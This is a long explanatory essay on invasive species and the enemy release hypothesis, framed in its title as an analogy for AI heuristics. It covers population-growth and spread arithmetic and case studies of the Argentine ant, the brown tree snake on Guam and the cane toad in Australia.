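# Invasive species and enemy release as a model for AI heuristics that spread out of control

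## Invasive species, enemy release and the arithmetic of spread

Invasive species are organisms that people have carried to a region where they did not evolve and that have then spread widely there. Many of them are unremarkable at home. One of the best-known explanations for the difference, the enemy release hypothesis, is that they spread partly because they left behind the predators, parasites and diseases that kept their numbers down. This raises the more general question of whether a behaviour can become dangerous without changing, because its surroundings have changed. A plant may set the same number of seeds on both sides of an ocean, yet be a scarce wildflower where insects eat nearly all of them and a weed where insects eat hardly any. The same question applies to the simple behaviours that AI systems learn, but ecologists have worked on it for much longer, so this section begins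 with their terms and arithmetic.

### From arrival to invasion

A species' native range is where it evolved, and its introduced range is where people have taken it. Botanists used to describe the move from one to the other as a series of barriers, while zoologists described it as a series of stages. In 2011 Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, in *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions*, merged the two into one scheme with four stages: transport, introduction, establishment and spread. The *invasion stages* glossary entry from IPBES, the intergovernmental biodiversity body, follows the same scheme.

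People introduce a species when they carry it past a natural barrier such as an ocean. Some introduced species, including most house plants, remain in captivity or cultivation. People bring in many fungi and invertebrates by accident and release them directly into the new environment. An introduced species becomes established when its members survive and reproduce for several generations, sustaining the population without further arrivals. An established species becomes invasive when it spreads widely from the place of introduction. The farther it spreads, the more its surroundings differ from those where it first established, so Blackburn and colleagues treat spread as a series of new establishments under increasingly varied conditions.

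The Convention on Biological Diversity and the American federal order on invasive species (Executive Order 13112) also include harm in their definitions of "invasive". Blackburn and colleagues leave it out because harm and spread don't always occur together. A single fox that reached Garden Island in Western Australia had an impact there without founding a population. Some widespread species appear to be benign, though in most cases this is probably because nobody has looked hard enough for harm. Here, "invasive" means spreading widely, with or without harm.

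A species' natural enemies are the predators, herbivores, parasites and pathogens that harm it. Specialist enemies attack one host or a few closely related ones, while generalists attack many. When a species moves to a new region and leaves a specialist behind, that specialist has no obvious replacement. Generalists, however, live almost everywhere and may quickly start attacking the new species.

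### How the hypothesis took shape

Charles Darwin made the core of the argument in 1859. In a passage of *On the Origin of Species*, which Darwin Online prints with the variants of every edition, he described two European plants, the cardoon and a tall thistle, that had covered square leagues of the plains of La Plata almost to the exclusion of everything else. Darwin wrote that nobody supposes such species had suddenly become more fertile. Conditions were favourable, so fewer of the old and the young died, nearly all the young could breed, and their numbers grew geometrically. He attributed the whole change to smaller losses, but did not identify in the passage which losses had shrunk.

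In *Hypothesis Description*, Heger, Jeschke and colleagues trace the enemy release hypothesis to a 1915 remark by the Swiss botanist Albert Thellung, the earliest mention they know of, though an implicit one. Thellung thought newly introduced plants spread mostly because their natural competitors are missing from the new area, and often because certain enemies are missing too. Later versions of the hypothesis dropped the competitors and kept the enemies.

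The English ecologist Charles Elton made the idea widely known. In 1927 he attributed the increase of the gypsy moth in North America to the absence of the parasites that hold it in check in Europe. In *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (1958), he called such events ecological explosions, choosing the word carefully because an explosion releases forces that other forces had been holding in. Daniel Simberloff and Anthony Ricciardi write in their introduction to the 2020 edition that the book grew out of three BBC radio talks for a lay audience, that Elton never ran studies to test its hypotheses, and that other scientists rarely cited it before the early 1990s. For some thirty years, then, the idea rested largely on striking cases.

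Later work usually cites the statement of the hypothesis in Keane and Crawley's 2002 paper, *Exotic plant invasions and the enemy release hypothesis*. They wrote that a plant species introduced to a new region should experience "a decrease in regulation by herbivores and other natural enemies", and that its distribution and abundance should increase as a result. This argument requires that natural enemies limit plant populations, that enemies in the new region suppress native plants more than the introduced species, and that the introduced species can respond to the reduced pressure with population growth. Field tests of these claims have given mixed results.

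Colautti, Ricciardi and colleagues (2004), in *Is invasion success explained by the enemy release hypothesis?*, describe several ways a species can lose enemies when it is introduced to a new region. A small group of founders may not carry the rare parasites of the original population. Infected individuals are more likely to die on the way. Zebra mussels can travel as free-floating larvae, which lack the parasites of the adults. Some parasites need several host species to complete their life cycle, and they die out where one of those hosts is missing. Nearly every introduced species loses enemies in these ways, including species that never become abundant, so a shorter list of enemies is weak evidence that losing enemies caused an invasion. Colautti and colleagues therefore distinguish enemy reduction, a fall in the number of enemy species, from enemy release, an actual effect on the host's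 population. They also doubt that losing rare parasites helps the host much, because the most common enemies typically do the most damage and are the most likely to arrive with the host.

The definition of enemy release has loosened since. A 2012 version called the absence of enemies "a cause of invasion success". In 2024, Heger and colleagues replaced it with "A reduced pressure by enemies in the non-native range contributes to invasion success." They dropped "absence" because enemies are rarely absent altogether. Pressure, as they use the term, combines the number of enemy species, the number of individual enemies and the damage each one does. They changed "is a cause of" to "contributes to" to better fit the controlled vocabularies that make hypotheses machine-readable, though the change also makes the claim more modest.

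The same paper splits the hypothesis into four testable statements: transport to a new range lowers the number of enemies a species has; an invasive species has fewer enemies in its introduced range than in its native range; it has fewer enemies than the native species around it; and reduced pressure from enemies improves its performance. A study can confirm any one of these without settling the others, and much of the disagreement in the field comes from treating them as one claim.

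### Checks, heuristics and tuned countermeasures

Applying the argument beyond predators and prey requires more general terms. A check is anything that limits the gains of a behaviour or a population, such as enemies, competitors, costs, rules or penalties.

A heuristic is a rule that triggers an action on certain cues, without working out the action's distant consequences. For example, someone waiting for a lift presses the button, and takes the still-closed door as a cue to press again. They do this without modelling how the lift allocates its cars, and the extra presses do no harm because the controller registers only one call per floor. That feature of the controller is a tuned countermeasure, meaning a check that evolution, experience or design has fitted to the particular behaviour it restrains. In a building where the controller counted every press as another waiting passenger, the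 same habit would send several cars to an almost empty landing.

Evolution also tunes countermeasures, and it can fit them to one particular attacker. One of Elton's main cases is chestnut blight, a fungal disease that came to the United States from Asia on nursery plants. The fungus does not harm its Asian host. American chestnuts were likewise unharmed by two native relatives of the fungus, but they had no resistance to the Asian one, and by 1950 most of them were dead except in the extreme south. The resistance of its host tree restrained the fungus in Asia, so this is not strictly enemy release. It is similar in that a check fitted to one attacker was present in one place and missing in another.

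### Growth as gains minus losses

Whether an introduced species dies out, lingers or explodes depends on a balance of births and deaths. Gurevitch, Fox and colleagues stress this in their own framework for biological invasions, which makes demography central. Let *r*, the growth rate, stand for gains minus losses per individual per year. Gains are births and losses are deaths from every cause. If *r* stays constant, a population that starts at *N*(0) has after *t* years reached

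*N*(*t*) = *N*(0) *e*^(*rt*)

where *e* is about 2.718. The population grows when *r* is positive and shrinks when it is negative. When it grows, it doubles every ln 2 / *r* years, or roughly 0.69 divided by *r*.

A species that gains 0.60 per individual a year and loses 0.55 to enemies has a growth rate, *r*, of 0.05 and doubles in about 14 years. If it moves to a place where losses to enemies are four fifths lower, at 0.11, *r* rises to 0.49 and the population doubles every 1.4 years. Over 20 years, 100 founders would grow to about 270 in the first place and 1.8 million in the second. Fertility is the same in both, which was Darwin's point about the thistles.

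A second species also gains 0.60 a year and grows at 0.05, but it loses 0.50 to competition and only 0.05 to enemies. Removing all its enemies would raise *r* from 0.05 to 0.10.

| Case | Gains | Lost to enemies | Lost to competition | *r* | Doubling time | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemies hold it down; at home | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.05 | 14 years | 2.7-fold |
| Same species; four fifths of enemy losses gone | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.49 | 1.4 years | about 18,000-fold |
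| Competitors hold it down; at home | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 14 years | 2.7-fold |
| Same species; all enemy losses gone | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 6.9 years | 7.4-fold |

Population counts at home would not distinguish the two species, because both grow slowly and both have enemies. They differ in whether enemies or competition mainly limits their growth, and only an experiment that removes one loss at a time would reveal this. Release from enemies matters where enemies held the population down. If the second species had instead escaped four fifths of its competition, its growth rate would have jumped to 0.45. This is why Thellung's older version of the hypothesis, which includes competitors, covers cases that the modern one misses.

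The example also shows why a partial release can be enough. The growth rate at home is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small percentage change in either number changes it by a large percentage. If the first species lost only a tenth of its enemy pressure, *r* would double, to 0.105. The second species would have to lose all its enemies to gain about as much.

The subtraction assumes that losses add up, but in nature they often do not. An animal that a predator would have caught may starve instead, in which case losing the predator does little to improve survival. Colautti and colleagues describe a similar effect in plants, where extra seeds bring little advantage if native competitors already limit how many seedlings can find light or water. The 0.49 in the table is therefore an upper bound on the benefit of losing enemies.

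Colautti and colleagues distinguish two ways a host can benefit from losing its enemies. In regulatory release, the host benefits directly because its enemies no longer kill or stunt it. A host with good defences gains little this way, because its enemies were doing it little harm. But if those defences used a lot of resources, the host can put them into growth or seed instead, which is called compensatory release. This can take generations, as natural selection removes individuals that still maintain defences they no longer need, and unlike regulatory release it changes the organism itself. Brian and Catford (2023), in *A mechanistic framework of enemy release*, combine both routes by treating the effect of release as the product of the enemies' impact, their diversity and the host's adaptation. A species may therefore lose many enemies and gain almost nothing if none of them had much impact.

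Exponential growth can stay inconspicuous for a long time. At a growth rate (*r*) of 0.49 per year, ten founders need 14 years to become 10,000, few enough to escape notice over a large region, and then only another 14 to become ten million. Elton remarked that ecological explosions may develop slowly. Variable years can also make a declining population appear to be growing. If a population doubles in good years and falls to 40 per cent of its size in equally frequent bad ones, the simple average of 2 and 0.4 suggests that it multiplies by 1.2 a year. Yet after one good year and one bad year it is at 2 × 0.4, or 80 per cent of its starting size, and it will die out if this pattern continues. For this reason Blackburn and colleagues use the long-run (geometric) mean to state the condition for failure. A population whose long-term *r* is below zero will not establish, even if its members survive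 and breed.

### Checks that slow growth and checks that tighten

In the worked example, each loss took a constant share of the population, regardless of its size. Such losses can slow growth, or reverse it if the share is large enough, but they cannot hold a population at a particular level. With *r* at 0.05 instead of 0.49, the population still reaches any given size, but takes about ten times as long.

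Other checks on growth strengthen as the population rises. Disease spreads more easily in a crowd, predators gather where prey is plentiful, and food runs short. Suppose that every additional 1,000 individuals add 0.01 to the yearly loss rate. A population with an initial growth rate of 0.05 then stops growing at 5,000, when the added losses equal that rate. A population with an initial growth rate of 0.49 stops at 49,000. Release from the constant losses has raised the ceiling about tenfold, which may be serious but is far less than 18,000-fold growth with no ceiling. If the species also escapes the check that strengthens with numbers, this ceiling disappears, and growth continues until another limit, usually food or space, stops it.

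Ecologists use "regulation" to mean control that tightens as a population grows, and Keane and Crawley use the word in their definition of enemy release. Soil microbes may regulate plants in this way. Researchers in two of the experiments that Colautti and colleagues review suggested that harmful microbes build up in the soil around a plant and limit its abundance at home, but do so less in the introduced range. Colautti and colleagues urge caution because such experiments did not separate the loss of harmful microbes from a gain in helpful ones.

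### Speed across the map, and the threshold below which nothing spreads

Growth alone does not make a species invasive, since it also has to move. The simplest model lets individuals scatter at random while they multiply. Its second ingredient is the dispersal rate *D*, in square kilometres per year, which measures how fast a group of individuals spreads out from a point. The density at distance *x* from the point of introduction after *t* years then varies roughly as

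*e*^(*rt* − *x*²/4*Dt*)

The first term in the exponent is growth and the second is thinning with distance. The edge of the population lies about where the two cancel, at *x* = 2√(*rD*) × *t*. The front therefore advances at a steady speed of

2√(*rD*)

With *D* at 1 square kilometre a year, the first species in the table advances 0.45 kilometres a year before release and 1.4 kilometres a year after it. Speed depends on the square root of the growth rate, so a nearly tenfold rise in growth rate only triples the speed. Dispersal enters the formula in the same way, so a hundredfold rise in *D* makes a population advance ten times faster, even if its enemies do not change. The model assumes that movement consists of many short steps. A lorry or ship that carries a few individuals 500 kilometres starts a new front far ahead of the old one, and actual spread can then be much faster than the formula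 predicts.

The model also assumes that a few individuals at the edge do as well as any others, or better. For many species they do worse. They may fail to find mates, or lack the numbers to defend themselves or to overwhelm a predator's appetite. When this disadvantage is severe enough, the species shows a strong Allee effect, after the American ecologist Warder Clyde Allee: a population below a threshold size shrinks, and one above it grows. (In a weak Allee effect, small populations grow more slowly than larger ones but still grow.)

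Enemies can create such a threshold. If a population would grow by 0.50 per individual per year without predators, and predators eat 20 animals a year regardless of how many there are, the threshold is 40 animals. Thirty founders would add 15 in a year and lose 20, so they would decline, while sixty would add 30 and lose 20, so they would increase. Predation slows growth less as the population rises, because the same 20 deaths are a smaller share of it. If the predators ate only 10 a year, the threshold would fall to 20 and the thirty founders would increase. Where enemies work in this way, a modest release can decide whether an introduction succeeds, and so can the number of founders. A strong Allee effect also slows the advance of an established species, because few individuals live at the edge of its range, and the speed 2√(*rD*) then overstates how fast it will spread.

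## Ordinary behaviours that ran away in a new place

Natural enemies are only one of the things that can limit a population in its native range. The Argentine ant, the brown tree snake and the cane toad each arrived in a new region with a simple rule of behaviour that had done no unusual damage where the species evolved. Each new region lacked something that had limited the rule's effects, and the species' population grew rapidly. The missing limit differed in each case, and only the toad comes close to the usual explanation that an invasive species has escaped its enemies.

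### Argentine ants and the smell of strangers

The Argentine ant (*Linepithema humile*) is a dark South American ant about two millimetres long. Its workers, like those of other ants, have a waxy coating whose chemistry varies between colonies. A worker leaves alone ants that smell like its own colony and attacks those that smell different, more fiercely when the difference is larger. *Behavioural and chemical evidence for multiple colonisation of the Argentine ant* describes maximum aggression towards a South African nest whose ants had a coating markedly different from all the others.

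In *Behavioral and genetic differentiation between native and introduced populations*, Suarez, Tsutsui and colleagues (1999) compared how often this rule leads to fights in the native and introduced ranges. They put one worker from each of two colonies into a small glass vial and watched for five minutes. In Argentina, 9 of 12 pairs of colonies fought. In the introduced range, 1 of 15 pairs fought in California and none of 7 in Chile, although some of the Chilean colonies were up to 110 kilometres apart.

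The Argentine ant is also much less prominent in its native range. At two Argentine reserves it found 9 of 30 tuna baits and monopolised only 4. In California, it kept native ants off an average of 76 per cent of the baits where its advancing front met them. Urban parks in Buenos Aires held 18 ant species, while a typical urban site in southern California has about three native ones. *Success of Introduced Argentine Ants Tied to Reduced Genetic Variation* (McDonald, 2000) reports that Ted Case, who led the research, found it "surprisingly difficult to find Argentine ants" in Argentina.

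Peace between colonies and high ant numbers could occur together for unrelated reasons, so Holway, Suarez and Case (1998) tested the link in the laboratory. They collected ants in southern California, where a few colonies still fight, and set up 44 small colonies of three queens and 500 workers each. Tubes connected each pair of colonies to a shared feeding area. Where the two colonies fought, more workers died, fewer went out to forage, and the ants collected food more slowly. The peaceful pairs produced more than three times as much brood and ended with about twice as many workers. In 10 of 15 peaceful pairs, the queens of both colonies came to share a nest. Five of the six fighting combinations included ants from one particular site, so some of the difference may come from a peculiarity of those ants.

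This kind of rivalry harms each colony more as colonies multiply, because each has more neighbours to fight. It can therefore hold a population at a certain level, unlike a loss that takes a constant share of the population. Without it, Argentine ants in California reach four to ten times the combined density of native ants in comparable uninvaded places, according to earlier work by Holway that Suarez and colleagues cite. They displace native ants by outnumbering them, since many of those ants are larger.

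A supercolony is a network of ant nests among which workers and queens move freely. The largest spans 1,000 kilometres in California, 6,000 in Europe and 2,800 in Australia (Moffett 2012, *Supercolonies of billions in an invasive ant*). Its Californian, European and Japanese branches probably descend from a single introduction out of South America, and their workers still do not attack each other, according to *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva*, a paper about a different invasive ant.

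Researchers disagree about why the fighting stopped. The Californian group proposed a genetic bottleneck, in which a few founders carried only a few of the original population's gene variants, so their descendants smell alike. On this account, workers still follow the rule of attacking ants that smell different, but they rarely meet any. At the three stretches of DNA that Suarez and colleagues examined, ants in Argentina had 17 variants and ants in California had 8, all of which also occur in Argentina.

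Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002), in *Evolution of supercolonies*, doubted that the bottleneck was tight enough. They collected ants at 33 sites along 6,000 kilometres of coast from Italy to Atlantic Spain and found two supercolonies. Workers from the same supercolony never fought, but workers from different supercolonies fought to the death in 98 per cent of trials. Ants hatched in the laboratory under identical conditions behaved the same way, so the difference in smell is largely genetic. Yet the European ants had lost only 28 per cent of the genetic variants present in an Argentine population, which implies at least six to thirteen founding queens.

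Giraud and colleagues therefore suggested a process of "genetic cleansing". Free of its old parasites and competitors, an introduced population becomes crowded, and neighbouring colonies meet more often. A colony with a rare smell fights almost all its neighbours, while one with a common smell fights few of them and grows faster. Over generations, the rare smells disappear. If this is right, enemy release may have started the process, and natural selection among the ants then removed the rivalry between colonies.

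The ants also form supercolonies at home, not the small family colonies that both explanations assume. *Native Supercolonies of Unrelated Individuals in the Invasive Argentine Ant* (Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues, 2006) found supercolonies in four native populations, where nestmates were effectively unrelated, as they were in six introduced populations. The native supercolonies were only 25 to 500 metres across, and some lay within 13 metres of a rival. *Dynamics and Genetic Structure of Argentine Ant Supercolonies in Their Native Range* (Vogel, Pedersen and colleagues, 2009) compared samples from 1999 and 2005 and found that others replaced about a third of these supercolonies every year, probably through strong competition.

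On this account, the ants became invasive with the social system they already had. They tolerated everyone in their own supercolony, and at home the hostile supercolonies around them kept each one small. In a place without such rivals, one supercolony could keep expanding. Even within Argentina, two introduced populations that Pedersen and colleagues sampled outside the native range had displaced most of the native ants. This account is the simplest of the three and rests on the most detailed genetic work, although low genetic diversity may still help prevent fighting within large supercolonies.

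*The diminutive supercolony* (Buczkowski, Vargo and Silverman, 2004) compared 16 colonies in the southeastern United States with 16 in California. No Californian pair fought, but 85.8 per cent of encounters between southeastern colonies ended in fighting, and nearly all the southeastern colonies occupied urban patches smaller than 2,500 square metres. The southeastern ants had 47 gene variants, while the Californian ones had 23. Buczkowski and colleagues think several separate introductions reached the Southeast, which would have brought rival colonies too. Colder winters and competition from the fire ant, another South American invader, may also keep the southeastern colonies small, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rivalry.

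In its native range, the Argentine ant was limited mostly by other Argentine ants, so its spread is not enemy release in the strict sense. Escaping parasites may also have helped it spread. Suarez and colleagues point to parasitic flies that interrupt the ant's foraging in Brazil, but Orr (2001) notes in *Host specificity of Pseudacteon (Diptera : Phoridae) parasitoids that attack Linepithema* that the ant has several forms in South America. Flies that attack one form may never have limited the form that spread abroad.

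### The brown tree snake on Guam

The brown tree snake (*Boiga irregularis*) comes from northern and eastern Australia, Papua New Guinea, Indonesia and the Solomon Islands. It climbs at night and eats the small animals it finds, whether they are moving or asleep. *Behavioral differences following ingestion of large meals* reports that it may switch between lying in wait and searching within a single night. In its native range it hunts birds whose ancestors lived with tree-climbing snakes. Ancestors that nested or roosted within easy reach of the snakes would have left fewer young. The forest birds of Guam, an island in the western Pacific, had no history of living with tree-climbing snakes.

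The snake reached Guam by accident around the end of the Second World War. *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response* reports that ten or fewer animals, possibly a single pregnant female, founded the population. By the 1980s their descendants occupied every land habitat on the island, and densities had passed 50 snakes per hectare.

The island's birds were disappearing over the same decades, and for years nobody knew why. Pesticides and disease were the early suspects. In her 1986 dissertation, *The Role of Disease and Predation in The Decline of Guam's Avifauna*, the ecologist Julie Savidge weighed disease against predation by the snake, noting that birds on nearby islands had remained relatively stable. *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake* (Savidge 1987) showed that the birds' range had shrunk as the snake's had grown. A disease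 spreading along the same route would have produced a similar pattern. But Savidge also put out traps baited with birds. Snakes took the bait at exceptionally high rates where wild birds had declined, and rarely or never where they were stable. Prey had refuges only in towns, on concrete or metal structures, and in the savanna.

According to Island Conservation (2025), Guam has lost 10 of its 12 original forest bird species, and the other two are functionally extinct, meaning too scarce to play their former role in the forest. Bats and reptiles also declined. Fritts and Rodda (1998) report in *The role of introduced species in the degradation of island ecosystems* that by 1990 most of the island's forest retained only three native vertebrate species, all small lizards. Bird populations on Saipan, Tinian and Rota, in the same island chain, remained in much better condition.

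A predator that depends on one kind of prey usually declines when that prey becomes scarce, which eases the pressure on the survivors. Savidge found that the snakes on Guam also relied heavily on small reptiles, which remained abundant and kept the snakes' density high while they wiped out the birds. If birds are a tenth of what a snake eats, losing them all removes only a tenth of its food. Fritts and Rodda add that some of the other prey were introduced species that had evolved alongside snakes elsewhere. These species could withstand the hunting, so they continued to feed the snakes while the native species died out.

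The damage also reached the trees, because about 70 per cent of the native tree species in Guam's limestone forest rely mainly on birds to spread their seeds, according to *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption*. Future Earth's *Invasive snake has impacts that cascade through forests on Guam* reports that the growth of new trees may have fallen by as much as 92 per cent. *Towards the genetic control of invasive species* suggests that many adult snakes no longer breed, perhaps because they lack food. If so, scarcity eventually began to limit the snake, but only after most of its vulnerable prey had gone.

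The snake did not have to change how it hunted to do this. In the growth equation, the birds' lack of defences raised the snake's gains, whereas the loss of an enemy would have reduced its losses. But naive prey cannot be the whole explanation. Fritts and Rodda found some support for four causes, which reinforced one another: the lack of a shared evolutionary history, the supply of alternative prey, the snake's exceptional ability as a predator, and the vulnerability of Guam's ecosystem. Because the evidence comes from one snake species on one island, nobody can say how much of the disaster would have remained if the birds had been wary or the lizards scarce.

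### The cane toad in Australia

The cane toad (*Rhinella marina*) is native to Central and South America. In 1935 sugar growers in Queensland imported it to eat the beetles damaging their crop. The toads did little to control the beetles, whose grubs live underground and whose adults feed on leaves above a toad's reach. The toads soon became pests themselves, and their introduction is one of the better-known failed attempts to control a pest by importing its enemy.

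A cane toad eats any small animal within reach and defends itself with poison from its skin glands, which acts on an attacker's heart. In the toad's native range, some predators have evolved the ability to eat it safely. Australia has no native toads, and its predators had no experience of the poison. They treated animals that looked like frogs as food, a rule that had worked with native frogs but could now kill them. More than 49 Australian snake species are potentially at risk, and almost all of them are poorly equipped to survive the dose they would be likely to swallow. The attacks that might have slowed the toads therefore also killed some of the predators.

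The toads' advance then sped up, whereas the simple model of spread predicts a constant speed. *It is lonely at the front* reports that the front moved 10 to 15 kilometres a year at first and later more than 60. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* (Hudson, McCurry and colleagues, 2016) likewise gives an increase from about 15 to 60. In the model, a fourfold increase in speed requires the product of growth rate and dispersal rate to rise sixteenfold.

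*Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads* (Phillips, Brown and colleagues, 2006) attributed the acceleration to evolution at the front. Suppose a hundred toads leave a pond, and in one season ninety travel 5 kilometres and ten travel 20. Those ten can mate only with each other. If speed is partly heritable, their offspring will be faster than average, and the fastest of those will be the first to reach the next pond. *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time* (Shine, Brown and Phillips, 2011) calls this spatial sorting. It does not require fast toads to survive better or leave more young.

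Easier country could also explain why the toads moved faster, so testing whether the difference was inherited required breeding them. Phillips, Brown and Shine (2010), in *Evolutionarily accelerated invasions*, bred toads from populations across the invaded range and found that the offspring of toads from the invasion front dispersed faster than those of toads from long-settled areas. A University of Waikato science blog describes a 2014 study by the same three researchers, which found that front toads and their offspring also moved in straighter lines.

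A comparison within Australia can't show whether the toads at the front sped up or those behind it slowed down once they had settled. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads*, a 2021 review, reports that toads are relatively sedentary in their native range and in Hawaii, where people also introduced them, so the fast toads of northern Australia are the ones that changed.

How the toads' bodies changed is less clear. The 2006 paper emphasised longer legs, but *It is lonely at the front* reports that leg length relative to body size fell as the toads spread across Australia and rose again only at the invasion front. Hudson and colleagues found differences in the head, limbs, shoulders and hips. *The accelerating anuran* reports that differences in hopping persist in toads raised in captivity, which suggests that the change is inherited, even if no single feature accounts for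 it.

The toad is therefore only a partial example of an unchanged behaviour that runs away in a new place. It arrived in Australia with the same diet and poison, and predators there were unprepared for it, but the later acceleration came from a change in the toads. A forecast based on the behaviour of the first arrivals would have been badly wrong, because toads would need 80 years to cover 1,200 kilometres at 15 kilometres a year but need only 20 years at 60. These studies measured movement rather than deaths, so they do not establish how much predators reduce toad numbers in the native range. A proper test of enemy release would need that information.

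### Four kinds of missing check

The three cases involve four kinds of check that a new region may lack.

| Missing check | What it does where it is present | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies | Kill or weaken the animal | Cane toad: Australian predators could not cope with its poison |
| Competitors | Take food or space that the animal would otherwise use | Argentine ant, in part: fire ants are largely absent from California |
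| Rivalry within the species | Makes neighbours spend lives and foraging time on fighting each other | Argentine ant: no hostile supercolonies nearby |
| Defences of the exploited | Reduce what the animal gains from each attempt | Brown tree snake: Guam's birds had no experience of such a predator |

Only the first is enemy release, and the toad is an unusual example. The hypothesis normally concerns enemies the species left behind, whereas Australia had plenty of predators that attacked the toad and died. None of the three cases is a clear example of lost competition. The fire ant's effect on the Argentine ant in the Southeast is plausible, but it is hard to separate from the effects of cold winters and the rivalry that persists there.

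The kinds also differ in which species would have to change before the check could return. Argentine ant colonies would have to become rivals again, whereas Guam's birds would have to start roosting out of the brown tree snake's reach. Introducing an enemy of the ant or the snake would not bring about either change, although it might reduce the ant's numbers. Counting the enemies that each species left behind would therefore miss the main cause in both cases.

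Ecologists studied these animals closely because their numbers exploded. The cases can show how a missing check contributes to an invasion, but not how often it leads to one, because the many introductions that failed or stayed small get far less study. The same species can also behave very differently in different introduced ranges. Argentine ants in the Carolinas and Georgia still live in small colonies that are hostile to one another, and cane toads in Hawaii never began travelling long distances as those in northern Australia did.

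## Does escape from enemies explain invasions?

Ecologists have surveyed hundreds of introduced species, and run experiments on a few, to find out how often the loss of enemies causes an invasion. Enemy release explains an invasion only if four claims are true: (1) the introduced population has fewer kinds of enemy than the species has at home; (2) it suffers less damage from them; (3) its members survive, grow or reproduce better as a result; and (4) this improvement is why the species spreads when other introduced species do not.

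Each of these claims can be true even if the next is false. A plant can escape most of the insect species that eat it and still lose as much leaf to the rest, and it can lose less leaf without producing more offspring. There is strong evidence that introduced species have fewer kinds of enemies, but the evidence gets weaker with each later claim.

### Fewer kinds of enemy

The broadest count for plants, by Charles Mitchell and Alison Power (2003; summarised in Torchin and Mitchell 2004), covers 473 species that people took from Europe to the United States. The plants had left behind more than 90 per cent of their European fungi and viruses, and had picked up only about 13 new ones for every 100 they lost. Plants other than crops lost 98 per cent of their rusts, smuts and powdery mildews, and crops lost 85 per cent. The plants lost only 45 per cent of their viruses, possibly because viruses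 are less closely tied to particular hosts.

Mark Torchin had led a similar survey of 26 animal species, including molluscs, crustaceans, fishes, birds and mammals. The average animal has 16 parasites at home, according to *Researchers find invasive species are healthy species*, a news release from the University of California, Santa Barbara. It brings fewer than three of them to a new region and acquires about four others there, leaving it with less than half its original number. The share of individuals infected also fell by more than half. Black rats kept an unusually high 38 per cent of their parasites, perhaps because ships have repeatedly carried rats to the same places.

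Lists of enemies can exaggerate the loss, partly because researchers look harder for parasites where a species is native. Colautti and colleagues report that only five of 26 randomly selected studies of parasites in rats, mosquitofish and rabbits dealt with the introduced range. A native range also contains many local populations, each with only some of the species' parasites. Suppose 40 parasite species attack a fish somewhere in Europe, but only 12 of them live in the harbour the founders came from, and ten of those survive the crossing. A comparison between continents would show a loss of three quarters, although the founders left only two parasite species behind. Mitchell and Power still found large losses after allowing for the size of each plant's range, as did Torchin's survey, which averaged the counts from separate populations instead of adding them up.

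Comparing lists of enemy species can also miss a real loss. A smut fungus that infects the flowers of the campion *Silene latifolia* would be listed in both the native and the introduced range, but it was present in 36 per cent of the native populations examined and only 8 per cent of the introduced ones.

### Less damage

A list gives every enemy the same weight, whether it kills its host or barely affects it. Torchin and Mitchell therefore define release by the harm that enemies do. For each parasite, let *M* be the average number per host and *V* its virulence, meaning the harm that each one causes. The release *R* is then

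*R* = Σ *MV* (native range) − Σ *MV* (introduced range)

where Σ means adding up over all the parasite species in that range. Suppose a snail at home carries 50 worms of a common kind, each of which lowers its yearly growth rate by 0.01, and one worm of each of eight rare kinds, each of which lowers it by 0.005. The common worm costs the snail 0.50 and the rare ones cost it 0.04 between them. If the snail escapes all eight rare kinds, it has lost eight of its nine parasites but only 7 per cent of the harm. Torchin and Mitchell knew of no study that had measured every term in the equation.

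Damage is easier to measure on leaves than inside animals. *The great escape* (Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues, 2023) compared leaf damage on 16 herbaceous plant species at five sites in Europe, where the species are native, and seven in Australia. One trained observer made all 11,600 damage estimates by eye, during each continent's growing season. The target was ten leaves on each of at least 12 plants per species at each site. The plants had 6.55 times as much leaf damage in Europe (95 per cent confidence interval about 3 to 14). All 16 species tended to have more damage there, but the difference was statistically significant for only half.

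This is the clearest evidence for lower damage, because the same observer used the same method on many species. Xirocostas and colleagues left out plants that Australia manages with imported enemies, so the result applies to introduced plants whose enemies nobody has deliberately brought in. They also measured only visible leaf damage, which misses harm to roots and seeds. A ratio also does not show how much the plant gains. If insects eat 7 per cent of a plant's leaves in its native range and 1 per cent in its introduced range, the damage is seven times as great in the native range, but the introduced plant keeps only another 6 per cent of its leaf area.

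Other comparisons show a smaller difference. *A review and meta-analysis of the enemy release hypothesis* (Meijer, Schilthuizen and colleagues, 2016) covers 68 datasets on plants and plant-eating insects. Introduced plants had fewer insect species than native plants in the same place, but neither the number of individual insects nor the amount of damage differed significantly. Few species feed on an introduced plant because most plant-eating insects are specialists. Those that do have few competitors, so they can become numerous. The result for damage came from only eight datasets that varied widely, and its confidence interval includes large differences in either direction, so it leaves open whether introduced and native plants suffer equal damage.

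*How strong is enemy release?* (Zeng, Schembri and colleagues, 2023) compiles a much larger set of 691 comparisons, covering plants, animals and algae. The comparisons are of enemy pressure, which included the diversity of enemies, the damage they caused and the fitness of their hosts. On average, a species experienced only 30 per cent as much pressure in its introduced range as in its native range. In 36 per cent of the comparisons, however, the introduced population was under more pressure than its comparison population or species.

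An introduced species may suffer more from its new enemies because it has no experience of them. A small founding group may also have brought only a few of the gene variants that protect the species against disease. *Prey naïveté rather than enemy release* describes an invasive spider that showed more sign of inexperience with a native predator than of escape from it. Unfamiliarity can harm the newcomer just as it harmed the Australian predators that met the cane toad.

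### Better survival, growth and reproduction

Zeng and colleagues also grouped their comparisons by what researchers had measured. Enemy release was consistently strong for enemy diversity, intermediate for damage, and not statistically significant for fitness, meaning how well the hosts did.

Some species may still benefit from losing their enemies. An average can hide large gains in some species, and the effect of enemies is harder to detect because fitness also depends on climate, soil and neighbours. But the pattern is what one would expect if many of the missing enemies had done little harm, or if something else had limited the hosts.

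The most direct test is to remove a species' enemies in both its native and introduced ranges. If the species has benefited from release, removing them should help it a lot in the native range but little in the introduced range, where it has already escaped them. Relatively few studies have done this, as *Escape from natural enemies depends on the enemies, the invader, and competition* points out.

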